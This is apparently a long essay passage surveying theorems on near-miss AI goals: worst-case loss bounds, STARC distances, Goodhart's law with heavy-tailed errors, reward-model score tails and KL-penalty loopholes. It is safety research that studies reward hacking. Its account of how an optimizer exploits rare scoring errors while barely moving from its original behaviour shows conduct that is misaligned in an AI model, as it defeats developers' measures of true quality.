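Wentworth and Turner then agreed on a way to state the problem. It involves the true goal u, an altered goal u′, and the set of reachable world states, which depends on the agent's powers and surroundings. The question is which errors keep the loss small, meaning that the best reachable state under u′ is also close to the best under u. Wentworth wanted a compact answer that would hold for many different limits on what is reachable. Turner liked the formulation but hadn't decided whether there were good theorems to find.

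Limits on which states are reachable can represent a society that blocks certain outcomes. They don't represent a quantilizer very well, because it doesn't choose the top-ranked state. To represent a quantilizer, one has to consider states that rank near the top on u′, and some of these may be much better than others.

Wentworth mentioned three ways of describing the errors: a set of them, a density over them (effectively a probability distribution), or a distance. Only a density supplies the probabilities that the almost-all reading needs. In the ten-good example, an error that moves a weight of 0.1 could leave the agent with 98% of the value or none, so distance alone doesn't determine how much value is lost.

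Wentworth offered a toy model to show what a compact answer might look like. In it, human value is a landscape where height is how good a state of the world is, and we are standing on the highest summit. Close to the summit, the shape of the ground depends on how sharply it curves in each direction. It might fall slowly along a ridge and steeply to either side. (The Hessian is a table of these curvatures, and its eigenvectors and eigenvalues give the main directions and the curvature in each.) If the agent can only move along the ridge, any state it can reach near the summit is still nearly as good as the best, but if it can also move sideways, an error that shifts its preferred state sideways leads to a much worse one.

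In this model, the more dangerous direction also depends on how one measures the error. Suppose that value falls by d² at a distance d from the summit in the steep direction, but only by 0.01d² along the ridge. If an error shifts the agent's preferred state by one unit, the loss is 1 in the steep direction and 0.01 along the ridge. Now suppose the error tilts the agent's goal, adding 0.1 to its score for every unit it moves in some direction. In the steep direction, the agent moves only 0.05 units before going further would lower its score, and the loss is 0.0025. Along the ridge it moves 5 units and the loss is 0.25, a hundred times as much, if the formula still holds that far out.

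Wentworth said that the model has a very long list of problems. One is that it describes value only near its maximum. In the two-good example, the model predicts a loss of 2d², where d is the distance of x from 0.5. When the agent weights x at 0.55, the predicted loss of 0.5% is very accurate. When the agent omits y, d is 0.5 and the predicted loss is 50%, but all of the value is actually lost.

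## What worst-case theorems prove about nearly correct goals

Turner hadn't decided whether there were good theorems about which errors keep the loss small. Several exist, and whether they support the existential reading depends on how distance between goals is measured. No near-miss goal is ruinous if a goal must be nearly right about every outcome to count as close. But if it only has to be nearly right on average, an extremely accurate goal can still be ruinous.

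### When the error is small everywhere

Sienicki and Sienicki's bound limits the loss to 2e when G and U differ by at most e on every outcome. The proof takes three lines. Let b be the best outcome by human lights and x the outcome the agent chooses. Then:

- U(x) ≥ G(x) − e, because G overrates x by at most e.
- G(x) ≥ G(b), because the agent chose x when it could have had b.
- G(b) ≥ U(b) − e, because G underrates b by at most e.

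Together these give U(x) ≥ U(b) − 2e, however many outcomes the agent searches through.

The agent can lose 99% of the value only if G is wrong by at least 0.495 about some outcome, so the existential and almost-all readings both fail for any smaller e. The bound is tight. Suppose two outcomes are worth 1 and 0.98, and G underrates the first by 0.01 and overrates the second by 0.01. The agent is then indifferent between them and may pick the worse one.

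The proof assumes that both goals are on a common scale. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that two sets of scores can be numerically close and still rank all outcomes in opposite orders. Suppose human scores run from 0 to 0.01 and the agent's score for each outcome is 0.01 minus the human one. The two scores never differ by more than 0.01, but the agent picks the worst outcome. It loses 0.01 points, which is within the 0.02 that the bound allows but is also the most it could lose. Rescaling both sets of scores to run from 0 to 1 makes the error obvious, because the agent's scores for the best and worst outcomes are then each wrong by a full point.

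### Many decisions in a row

Turner mentions a version of the bound for agents that make a long series of decisions. Such an agent often tries to maximize the total of a reward function that scores each step. If every score is off by at most e, the total over T steps is off by at most eT, and the same proof gives a loss of at most 2eT, or 2e per step.

How reassuring this is depends on how much value each step could have had. With e = 0.01 and 100 steps, the agent loses at most 2 points. If every step could have been worth 1 point, that is 2% of the total. If only one step could have been worth anything, the total is at most 1 point, so the bound doesn't rule out losing all of it.

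Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy constructed an example with this problem in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025). They begin with Alice, who dislikes vegetables but chooses them over ice cream to stay healthy. An AI assistant that sees her choice might mistake the means for an end and conclude that she enjoys vegetables.

The formal example has three states. Each step in the common state gives a reward of 0, each step in the means gives −1, and each step in the end gives a large reward, M. On each step, an agent trying to leave the common state has a small chance of reaching the means. From there it can stay or move to the end, after which it returns to the common state. Suppose M is 1,000 and the chance of leaving the common state is 1 in 1,000. A round trip takes about 1,002 steps and earns 999 points, so the best policy averages almost 1 point per step.

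Now suppose the agent's reward function gives the means a score of 1 instead of −1. By its own scores, the agent gets 1 point per step by staying there, slightly more than the 0.999 it would average from round trips. So it stays there forever, and its true average is −1, the lowest possible. The error is 2 points at one state, only 0.2% of the range of scores from −1 to 1,000, but the true averages of the best and worst policies are only about 2 points apart.

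The theorem concerns goals that mix the true reward with the value of being well placed for future rewards. For any fixed degree of mixing, however slight, there are versions of the example in which every goal mixed to at least that degree leads to the worst possible average reward. The degree of mixing is fixed first, and the environment is then made harsh enough to produce this result. In the version above, where M is 1,000, the threshold is about 0.2%, and less mixing than that does no harm. Marklund and colleagues say that the theorem applies only to their example, though they expect similar trouble wherever the ends are hard to revisit and an unpleasant means is easy to revisit.

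They also describe how such an error might arise. If people choose partly with the future in mind, but a standard learning method assumes they choose only for immediate reward, the method can treat all of the future value as reward. This at least connects an error to a process that produces it. But in their cleanest result, the method treats future value entirely as reward, so the learned goal isn't a near miss by their own measure.

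### A distance that guarantees a small loss

Skalse and colleagues designed the STARC distances between reward functions to avoid these problems of scale. A STARC distance first removes differences that can't affect the ranking of policies, such as a bonus for entering a state that is offset by a penalty for leaving it. It then puts both reward functions on a standard scale and measures how far apart they are. The distance is zero exactly when the two functions rank all policies in the same order.

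Suppose an agent moves from one policy to another that its own goal ranks at least as high. Skalse and colleagues prove that

true value lost ≤ K · (value of best policy − value of worst policy) · d,

where d is the STARC distance and K is a constant. This holds for all pairs of reward functions, so if d is small enough compared with 1/K, no near-miss goal is ruinous. The theorem requires finitely many states and actions, and K can depend on the environment. If K were 1,000, a distance of 0.001 would guarantee nothing.

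There is also a proven lower bound. If the agent's reward function is at distance d from the true one, it ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order or as equal, and choosing the worse of the two loses at least a constant times d in true reward. This loss might never occur in practice, because the pair needn't include the policy that the agent's reward function ranks highest.

Any other distance with both bounds must agree with the STARC distances up to constant factors. So in this setting, developers who want a distance that is small exactly when the worst possible loss is small have essentially one choice. That distance is hard to measure because, as Skalse and colleagues note, accuracy on test data may not carry over to the situations the agent reaches by optimizing.

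### One wrong score in a million

A railway with 20 two-way switches has about a million possible settings. Suppose no setting's correct score is above 1, and an agent scores every setting correctly except one, a pile-up, which it scores 2 instead of 0. Its average error is about two millionths of a point, but it chooses the pile-up because that setting has the highest score, and so it loses all the value it could have achieved.

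An inspector checking random settings would need about 3 million checks to have a 95% chance of finding the mistake. The 2e bound still holds, but the largest error, e, is 2, so the bound is now 4, too loose to rule out a bad outcome.

The example also works without a score of 2. Someone might object that the 2 breaks the rule about common scales, and that halving all the agent's scores so that they run from 0 to 1 makes it wrong about nearly every setting. Suppose instead that one setting is worth 1 and every other is worth at most 0.999. If the agent gives the pile-up a 1 and lowers the best setting to 0.999, it still chooses the pile-up, and its average error is about one millionth.

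Cross and colleagues prove a general version for worlds with finitely many outcomes, each scored between 0 and 1. They measure closeness by the share of outcomes that the two goals score differently. If people consider no outcome perfect, some goal that differs from theirs on a single outcome leads to total loss. If people consider some outcomes perfect and use at least three different scores, such a goal has to misscore every perfect outcome and one other. With 10,000 perfect outcomes out of a million, that means 10,001 errors, or just over 1% of all outcomes. The average size of the error can still be tiny, because the goal only has to score each perfect outcome slightly too low.

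In a world with finitely many outcomes, a low enough average error rules out ruin. The loss can't exceed the combined errors on the best outcome and the chosen one, so it can't exceed the sum of all the errors. With a million outcomes, an average error below 0.99 millionths therefore keeps the loss below 99%. With 30 switches there are about a billion possible settings, so the average error must be about a thousand times smaller for the same guarantee. Each extra switch doubles the number of settings and so halves the average error that guarantees this bound.

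The threshold disappears in a continuous world. Cross and colleagues represent outcomes as points in a box with any number of dimensions, and both goals as continuous functions whose scores run from exactly 0 to exactly 1. The developers draw outcomes from a smooth sampling distribution, and a goal passes their test if the chance that it disagrees with human value by more than some tolerance is below some limit. For every human value function of this kind, every tolerance and every limit above zero, at least one goal passes the test even though optimizing it more and more strongly drives human value to its minimum. The proof constructs such a goal by adding a very thin spike to the human value function at its worst point. This establishes the existential reading at every level of accuracy on this measure.

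A test that always checked the single worst outcome would catch the spike. But a goal with its spike right next to that outcome could still pass, and its loss could be arbitrarily close to total.

Smoothness in real goals would be a good defence against such thin spikes when there are few dimensions, but almost none when there are many. Suppose the error can't change by more than 10 points per unit of distance. On a line of length 1, a spike of height 1 then has to be fairly wide, and it adds at least 0.05 to the average error. In a box with 100 dimensions, a spike with the same slope can add less than 1 part in 10^140.

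### How hard the agent has to search

An agent can lose everything to a spike only if it finds the spike. Cross and colleagues' exponential formula from the first section gives an idea of how hard it has to search. Suppose all settings of the 20-switch railway start out equally likely, the pile-up scores 2, and every other setting scores 1. The chance of the pile-up is then about 2% at k = 10 and 99.8% at k = 20. With 30 switches, it is only about 31% at k = 20.

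So the required power grows slowly as the world gets bigger, but no single amount of power is dangerous for every spike, because we can always imagine a thinner one. *Weak vs Quantitative Extinction-level Goodhart's Law*, a post on the Alignment Forum, recommends making this distinction clear. "For every misspecified goal, some amount of optimization is dangerous" is a much weaker claim than "some amount of optimization is dangerous for every misspecified goal".

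Some common training methods may never find the spike. Policy gradient methods make a system's high-scoring outputs more likely, but each output affects training in proportion to how likely it already is. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves that a wrong reward has a negligible effect if the output it applies to is unlikely enough when training starts. So a pile-up that the system would try once in a million attempts may do no harm, although an agent that plans by comparing all million settings would choose it immediately.

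Limits on optimization can also provide guarantees directly. Let d now be the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the agent's behaviour has moved from some starting behaviour. According to *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), if the errors in the scores all lie in a range of width M, the average amount by which the agent's scores exceed the true ones can change by at most M√(d/2). In the railway example M is 2, so an agent with d = 0.0002 can add at most 0.02 to the gap. An agent that puts all its weight on one setting has d = 13.9, which gives a bound of 5.3. That bound is useless because the gap can't exceed 2. Even a useful bound doesn't imply that the agent does its task better than before.

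There is a continuum between average error and worst-case error. If an agent makes no outcome more than C times as likely as it was in the training data, its average squared error is at most C times the average on the data, which is 0.000004 in the railway example. With C = 100, the agent's typical error is at most √0.0004, or 0.02. With C = 1,000,000, which allows the agent to choose one setting with certainty, the limit is 2, the full size of the mistake. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) uses a "tilted" average that covers the same range with a single parameter. At 0 it equals the ordinary average squared error, and as the parameter rises it approaches the largest squared error, which is 4 for the railway. The standard formula gives 0.000004 for the railway at 0, about 0.00005 at 1 and about 1.2 at 5.

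A better proof would not remove the square-root dependence. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) proves a lower bound on the loss of systems that learn from a fixed set of data, where C limits how poorly the data may cover good choices. For every learning method, there is some true reward function for which, with a probability that stays above zero, the loss is at least of the order of √(C × average squared error), plus a term that shrinks as the data grow. The true reward is chosen after the learning method, as if an opponent could pick human values to exploit the method's weaknesses. Actual human values might lead to a much smaller loss.

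### Goals that leave something out

The spike theorems concern some near-miss goals, while *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a result about every goal that omits at least one thing people care about. In its model, an outcome has several attributes, people always prefer more of each, and limited resources force trade-offs between them. Each attribute has a minimum value. If the agent settles on a final outcome, every attribute that its goal omits ends up at its minimum, because otherwise the agent could lower that attribute further and use the freed resources to increase something in its goal.

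The main theorem assumes a compactness condition. Roughly, for any level of utility, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or worse than that level. Under this condition, optimizing any continuous goal that increases in the attributes it includes eventually brings utility down to any chosen level or below, if the floor of any one omitted attribute is low enough.

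Neth's example of happiness and beauty from the previous section meets the condition. With a floor of 0 for beauty, the agent that cares only about happiness kept 64% of the attainable value, which is the sum of the two. If beauty can fall to −10, the agent gets 4.32 units of happiness instead of 4.25, and total value is −5.68. With a floor of −100, total value is about −95.7, because the agent places no value on beauty and gives up 100 units of it to gain 0.07 units of happiness.

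The unlimited loss therefore comes from letting the floor on beauty drop without limit. With the floor at 0, the theorem's condition still holds, but the agent delivers most of the value. The condition can also fail. If happiness and beauty trade off one for one, so that x + y ≤ 10, an agent that ignores beauty may push it down to −100 while raising happiness to 110, which leaves value at 10. The condition also fails if people's concern for beauty is limited, so that even the ugliest possible world lowers value by at most 3 units.

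For omission errors, this result is close to the universal reading. It is the same whether the goal omits one attribute out of a thousand or 999 of them. But it depends heavily on the assumptions, which together with low enough floors make every attribute critical. In the ten-component example, only two components were critical. Whether human value has two critical components or a thousand depends on facts about people that the theorem doesn't establish. Neth also argues that two other conditions capture this kind of failure better than the compactness condition does.

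Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also found two ways to avoid this failure. If the agent must leave the omitted attributes unchanged, and its goal is otherwise correct, any improvement on that goal is a real improvement for people. People can also replace the goal at regular intervals with one that covers whatever they currently care about most. This works if the agent doesn't waste resources or change the world too quickly between updates. By combining both methods, people can in theory reach the best outcome with a series of goals that each leave out most of what they value.

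A more recent result also covers all incomplete goals, but its conclusion is weaker. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) starts from five axioms, including that quality has many dimensions and that evaluators can't check all of them. It follows that any optimized agent puts too little effort into the unchecked dimensions. The shortfall might be only 1%, so this alone doesn't imply a large loss. The paper also argues that the problem grows without bound as agents gain more tools, but that is because the share of quality that evaluators check falls towards zero, and by then the goal is no longer a near miss.

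### Goals that leave nothing out

An agent can care about everything people care about and still ruin the outcome. In another of their models, Cross and colleagues consider goals that increase in all the same attributes as human value but may trade them off differently. An agent with such a goal always reaches the Pareto frontier, where it can't improve one attribute without reducing another. They prove that, when the set of possible outcomes is bounded, some goal of this kind brings human value down to a given level if and only if the frontier contains a point that people value at that level or lower.

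In one example, an agent runs a restaurant and cares about both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. It might buy the cheapest ingredients and sacrifice satisfaction completely. But the theorem doesn't limit how different the trade-offs are, so the ruinous goal may be far from human values.

Such a goal can have nearly the right weights and still be far from U. In the two-good example, where U = 2√(xy) and x + y = 1, the goal G = 0.51x + 0.49y includes both goods and weights them almost correctly. But G doesn't reward balance as U does, so an agent maximizing G puts everything into x, which makes U zero. The 2e bound reflects this error, which counting missing terms or comparing weights would not reveal, because G exceeds U by 0.51 at the chosen outcome.

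One theorem covers almost every imperfect goal, but it doesn't prove the universal reading. A 2022 paper by Joar Skalse and three colleagues calls a pair of reward functions hackable if they rank some two policies in opposite orders. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates their result: if the set of available policies contains an open set, meaning that small changes to some policy in any direction are also available, then any two reward functions that aren't hackable must be equivalent, unless one of them is indifferent between all the policies. So almost any imperfect goal is hackable, but the definition requires only one disagreement, of any size. The agent that weights x at 0.55 instead of 0.5 has a hackable goal because it prefers its own division of resources to the even one, yet it loses only 0.5% of the value. When there are only finitely many policies, even the conclusion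 that almost any imperfect goal is hackable generally fails, because outside some degenerate cases there are always unhackable goals that aren't equivalent to the true one.

### How much information a safe goal needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) reach a conclusion that sounds like the almost-all reading. Under their conditions, "virtually any" fixed goal that scores outcomes leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe. They ask how many bits of information the goal contains about what people want, not how often it is wrong.

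Marklund and colleagues prove that an agent can stay above a safety threshold on average only if its goal contains at least D/p bits. p is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. D is roughly the number of bits needed to pick out a safe outcome. Suppose p is one in a million, the threshold is 0.5 and optimizing an arbitrary goal would yield about 0.001. Then D is about 4 bits, and the goal needs 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. That isn't much, but they think that for a real coding agent, describing one outcome might take terabytes, and a safe goal might need to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

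The main theorem assumes that the scores of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one future is good reveals nothing about a nearly identical one. An extension lets outcomes in the same group share a score, but the groups are still independent. People's values probably have much more structure than that, and a learner could use it.

The result is also about how hard it is to get close to human values, not what happens once a goal is close. A goal that is right about all but one of a million railway settings contains nearly all the information there is, which is easily enough bits, but optimizing for it still causes the pile-up.

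### The same average error, with and without ruin

The theorem about spikes means that a laboratory can't certify its agent as safe by knowing only that the agent's average error is small. Still, Cross and colleagues call the goal in their proof "not particularly natural", and they expect the most natural goals that pass a strict test to be well aligned. They write that calculating the probability of a catastrophe would require specifying a distribution from which the agent's goal comes, and their model doesn't include one.

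Two imaginary training processes show how much that distribution matters. Both produce agents for the 20-switch railway with an average error of two millionths. Agents from the first process score every setting correctly except the pile-up, which they score at 2, so they all cause the pile-up. Agents from the second process misjudge every setting by two millionths, so none of them can lose more than four millionths of the value.

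## What follows when errors are drawn at random

A thin spike at the worst outcome shows that ruinous near-miss goals exist, but it gives no reason to expect one. One can estimate how often small errors are ruinous by assuming they are drawn at random from a specified distribution and calculating the loss. The result depends mainly on how common very large errors are and on how many components of human value are critical.

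### When the best score is no evidence

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one when people start to target it, as when a school maximizes test scores. In the extremal form of the law, a correlation that holds in ordinary cases breaks down at extreme scores. Carlsmith calls the literature on this the closest thing he has seen to a formal argument for fragility.

His reconstruction starts with a slightly wrong goal that agrees fairly well with the true one over a limited set of options. A strong optimizer searches a much larger set, where the two goals no longer agree. The highest possible score on the wrong goal is then no evidence of true value, so we should expect the chosen option to be about as good as a random one. If a random option is worthless, as a random arrangement of matter and energy would be to most people, nearly all value is lost.

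If this argument works, it supports the almost-all reading, because the direction of the error doesn't matter. But Carlsmith says it isn't airtight, and that someone would have to say a lot more about when and why the correlation breaks down.

The argument works only if the top score carries no information about true value, which is a much stronger assumption than it may seem. Even if the errors are unrelated to true value, a high score is usually still good evidence of high true value, just as a thermometer with random faults still tends to read high on hot days.

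The argument also holds only if random options are worthless, which depends on what the options are. In the two-good example, a random division of the resources keeps 79% of the value on average. A random answer from a trained chatbot is usually readable and harmless. So an optimizer that does no better than chance can be catastrophic or merely useless, depending on the setting.

### Small errors with thin tails

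Suppose the true values of the options follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A random option is then worth 0 on average, in line with Carlsmith's claim that random options are worthless. The agent scores each option at its true value plus an error, drawn separately for each option from a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1.

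The variances of value and error are 1 and 0.01, so the scores have a variance of 1.01 and a standard deviation of about 1.005. On average, value accounts for 1/1.01 of any given score and error for the rest. Let M be the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution, which is about 3.2 for a thousand draws and 4.9 for a million. Then:

- The best true value on offer is about M.
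- The top score is about 1.005M.
- The expected true value of the top scorer is 1.005M / 1.01, or 0.995M.

M cancels, so the agent keeps about 99.5% of the attainable value no matter how many options it searches. The result also varies little from one draw of the errors to the next. With a million options, the agent gets about 4.84 points, give or take 0.1, instead of 4.86.

More generally, if the error's standard deviation is ε times that of the true value, the agent keeps 1/√(1 + ε²) of the value. This fraction equals the correlation between score and value, which El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) calculate in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. An error as large as the value (ε = 1) leaves 71%. To lose 99% of the value, the error would have to be about 100 times as large as the value, which is too large to count as a near miss.

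These calculations assume that error and value are independent. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop that assumption but still assume the two are jointly normal. They prove that true value still grows without limit as long as it varies more than the error does. In the example above, their formula implies that the agent keeps at least 99.5% of the value whether the errors tend to favour good options or bad ones.

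### The same error with a heavy tail

A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. In Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, for example, doubling an already large threshold makes values above it only about 8 times as rare. In the standard normal distribution, values above 10 are about 40 quadrillion times as rare as values above 5.

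If the errors follow this t distribution, scaled down so that their standard deviation is again 0.1, the correlation between score and value is still 99.5%. With a thousand options, the largest error is typically about 0.6 and the best true value is 3.2, so the agent still chooses well. With a million options, the largest error is about 6, which exceeds the best true value of 4.9, and the agent gets about 20% of the attainable value. With a billion options, the largest error is about 60, the best true value is 6, and the agent gets about 1%.

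A high score can come from a high true value or from a large error, and a very high score usually comes from whichever is less rare. When both have thin tails, most of a very high score comes from the quantity that varies more, which here is true value. When only the error has a heavy tail, a single enormous error is by far the most likely explanation, so the score is almost no evidence of true value.

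Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version. They model optimization by considering only the options whose score is above some threshold and then raising the threshold. If error and value are independent and the error's tail is heavy and sufficiently heavier than the value's, the average true value of the remaining options falls back to that of a random option. If the error's tail is thin enough and value has no upper limit, average true value grows without limit. (Growing without limit isn't the same as keeping most of what is attainable. With normal errors ten times as large as the value, the agent does better and better but never keeps more than about 10%.)

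So the almost-all reading is true if errors are independent and heavy-tailed, random options are worthless, and the search is large enough. Some errors must also be large even though the average error is small, because the uniform bound rules out large losses when every error is small.

Human value may have an upper limit, unlike the normal distribution. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, work out what happens in that case when an agent picks the best-scoring of N options and N keeps growing:

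| Independent error | Expected true value of the chosen option |
|---|---|
| Normal | Rises to the maximum |
| Laplace (two exponential tails) | Rises to a plateau below the maximum |
| Heavy-tailed | Eventually returns to the average |

The plateau can be close to the maximum. El-Mhamdi and Hoang study a case in which true value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential. If the average error is 0.03, the expected true value levels off at 0.97. With exponential errors, another 0.03 of error is equally unlikely however large the error already is, so raising the threshold beyond a certain point no longer changes the expected true value.

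Heavy-tailed errors can also make selecting too strictly harmful. When true value has an upper limit and the errors follow a power law, El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that selection can become harmful once the agent keeps less than a fraction of about √(1/ρ² − 1) of the options, where ρ is the correlation. For a correlation of 0.99, that is the top 14%. To select the top 1% safely, the agent would need a correlation of about 0.99995.

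True value can also have a heavy tail. If its tail is heavier than the error's, the agent does well, because the highest scores nearly always belong to exceptionally good options, and the correlation between score and value among these top-scoring options approaches 1. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) applies the same comparison of tails to general-purpose AI, whose training objective is at best a proxy for what people want.

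### Familiar and unfamiliar options

In Carlsmith's version of the argument, the correlation holds among familiar options and fails in the larger space that a strong optimizer searches, which is not quite a claim about tails. The normal example can represent this if one option in a million is unfamiliar and the errors for unfamiliar options have a standard deviation of 10 instead of 0.1.

The overall correlation is still about 99.5% because unfamiliar options are rare. A search through a thousand options will almost certainly include none. But a search through a billion will contain about a thousand, and the best-scoring of these will score about 33, of which only about 0.3 is true value. No familiar option scores much above 6, so the agent chooses the unfamiliar one and keeps about 5% of the attainable value. Errors are normally distributed within each kind of option, but the mixture behaves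 like a heavy-tailed distribution over this range.

This is probably the most plausible way for Carlsmith's argument to work, since a learned goal may well be less accurate about things missing from its training. But it works only if the errors for unfamiliar options are large compared with the differences in true value. If the standard deviation of the errors were 0.3 for unfamiliar options and 0.1 for the rest, the agent would still keep about 99.5%.

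Tests must also use enough samples to find the problem. Gui and colleagues prove that a flaw confined to the top fraction δ of scores has little effect until the agent picks from about 1/δ options. A test with a thousand samples therefore can't rule out a collapse that begins when the agent picks from a million options.

### Errors that favour bad options

Thin-tailed errors don't guarantee safety if their size depends on the true value. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true values are normal with a standard deviation of 1. Options worth between −1 and 1 have normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all the others have no error. The errors have thin tails and average 0 at every true value. Still, as the number of options grows, the highest scores all come to belong to options worth at most 1, while the value of the best option keeps rising.

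This example relies on an error larger than the differences in true value. If the error's standard deviation were 0.1 instead of 2, the middling options would almost never outscore the excellent ones.

When value has an upper limit, a smaller error is in theory enough to make selection fail. Gui and colleagues prove that if errors are normally distributed but vary most for the worst options, the value of the top-scoring option approaches the worst possible as the set of options grows. One simulated scoring rule that failed in this way still had a ranking accuracy of about 83%.

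Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, estimate how large the search has to be. They consider right and wrong answers whose scores are both normal, with right answers scoring higher on average and wrong answers varying more. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly

n = exp(d² / 2s²),

where d is the gap between the average scores and s is the difference between the standard deviations. Let d be 1. If the standard deviations are 0.3 for wrong answers and 0.1 for right ones, n is about 270,000. If they are 0.1 and 0.05, n is about 10⁸⁷.

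So when errors are small and thin-tailed, an agent must search far more options before the trouble appears, but it can still appear if the agent can search any number of them. There are about 10²⁴⁰⁸ possible 1,000-byte plans, and an agent that could find the highest-scoring one might exceed even the second figure. No agent could do this by sampling plans one at a time, but one that reasons about which plans score well might come closer.

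If errors are heavy-tailed and large errors are more common for bad options, the outcome can be worse than choosing at random. In one such example from Majka and El-Mhamdi, true value is at least 0 and averages 1, but options that score above a threshold m have an average true value of only about 1/m², or 0.01 for a threshold of 10. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which true value falls without limit because the errors have heavier tails for worse options, even though they average 0 and have the same variance at every level of value.

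These two results show only that such failures are possible, since their creators chose the dependence to produce the failure. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a somewhat less contrived case, in which a system recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever they have already seen. The measure used to choose the system underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 candidate systems, the measure has a correlation of 0.8 with the true goal, but the system that scores highest on the measure gets 986 points on the true goal, while the best system gets 56,539. One wrong number in an otherwise correct model of the user causes this 98% loss. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't consider the simulation compelling evidence about what happens in practice.

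### Which tails do real scores have?

Developers often train a language model to produce answers that a second model, called a reward model, scores highly. Kwa and colleagues examined the scores that two openly available reward models gave to text. The first model scored 30,000 random strings. The second scored random strings and 16,000 texts written by a chatbot, and the researchers then searched for strings that it would give exceptionally high scores. The scores looked roughly normally distributed in most of these tests, though the second model's results on random strings were ambiguous. The search found no scores extreme enough to suggest a heavy tail.

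This is indirect evidence that the errors have thin tails too, because a score is the sum of value and error. Kwa and colleagues think the errors probably aren't independent of true value, and that heavy-tailed errors could appear in future systems because heavy tails are common elsewhere.

They also show why a standard safeguard wouldn't help if that happened. Developers usually penalize the language model for moving away from its original behaviour, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Suppose that answers scoring over a million points have a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ in the original model. A new model that gives such an answer once in 100,000 times, and otherwise behaves like the original, gains at least 10 points on average. Its divergence is about 0.0003, less than 1/600 that of a system that always picks the better of two answers. Nearly all its answers are the same as before,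 so their average true value needn't improve.

Kwa and colleagues prove that, for any heavy-tailed score, some model of this kind gets an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small divergence. But the proof doesn't show that training would find such a model. They think training under the usual penalty would more likely move the model far from its original behaviour, in which case true value might rise.

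Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, deliberately created heavy tails by raising the size of each score to a power as high as 10 while keeping its sign. With a power of 8, a score of 2 becomes 256 and a score of 0.5 becomes 0.004. When they trained a language model on the altered scores with the usual penalty, its quality, measured by a stronger reward model, first rose and then collapsed. With a penalty that is more severe for large changes in probability, quality rose and levelled off.

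The alteration never changes which of two answers scores higher, so an agent that chose the top-ranked answer would behave as before. Such an agent does well only if the top-ranked answers are good. Gui and colleagues checked this for 65 combinations of a reward model and a type of task. In six, all of them coding tasks, answers in the top eighth by score were worse than average. In the other 59 they weren't, but the search was very small, with only 32 candidate answers per question.

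### Hundreds of critical components

Yudkowsky claims that more than one single blow could destroy the value of the future. This could turn into the almost-all reading if there are enough possible blows. Suppose that human value has m critical components and that training gets each one wrong with probability p, independently of the others. Here, "wrong" means that the component is effectively missing. The chance that all of them are right is

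(1 − p)^m.

With p = 0.01, the chance that every component is right is 95% for 5 components, 83% for 18 and 0.7% for 500. A typical goal with 500 components gets 5 wrong and 99% right, but more than 99 in 100 such goals are ruinous. If we measure distance by counting wrong components, this is the almost-all reading, and it holds without heavy tails or unfamiliar options.

With p = 0.01, the chance of ruin reaches 99% at 459 critical components. Frankena's list has only 18 entries. If all of them were critical, the chance of a training error in each would have to be 23% to produce the same chance of ruin. If only three were critical, it would have to be 78%.

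The answer doesn't depend on how finely someone divides up human values, as long as p changes too. If the chance of getting friendship wrong is 1%, splitting it into ten critical parts gives each part a chance of about 0.1%, and the total chance of getting friendship wrong stays about 1%. When p is small, the chance that everything is right is about e^(−mp), where mp is the average number of critical components that go wrong. This average has to be about 4.6 for a 99% chance of ruin. The argument therefore works only if a typical near-miss goal contains several mistakes, each ruinous on its own.

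The chance of ruin also depends on whether the errors are independent. Suppose training gets all 500 components right 99% of the time and misses all 500 otherwise, perhaps because it fails to learn from people at all. Each component still goes wrong 1% of the time, but the chance of ruin is 1% instead of the 99.3% that independent errors would give. If the components instead fall into five independent groups whose members succeed or fail together, the chance of ruin is about 5%. Some errors probably do go together, since a system that has learned what friendship is has probably learned something about loyalty and affection too, but nobody has measured how strongly they are correlated.

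### No easy eutopia

In *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), the Forethought essay that defines value through gambles with extinction, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill put a probability distribution on futures rather than on errors in a goal. They ask what fraction of the futures in which humanity survives would achieve most of the possible value, weighting each future by how likely it is if there is no serious, coordinated effort to bring about the best outcomes.

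They compare futures with the best feasible future, which is as good as the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A near-best future, or eutopia, has at least 90% of the best feasible future's value, and a mostly-great future has at least 50%. A moral view is fussy if it implies that mostly-great futures are very unlikely (say, less than 1% probable), and easygoing if it counts a wide range of futures as mostly great.

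Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most plausible moral views are fussy. They test them on a "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion people live happy, free lives on Earth or beyond, war has ended and nature has recovered. Whether this counts as mostly great depends on how value adds up:

- If value grows in proportion to the resources people use well, it doesn't come close. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so even an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of what was possible.
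- If the value of the whole universe has an upper limit, the result is much the same. Humanity's part of the universe is so small that its contribution is still roughly proportional to the resources it uses.
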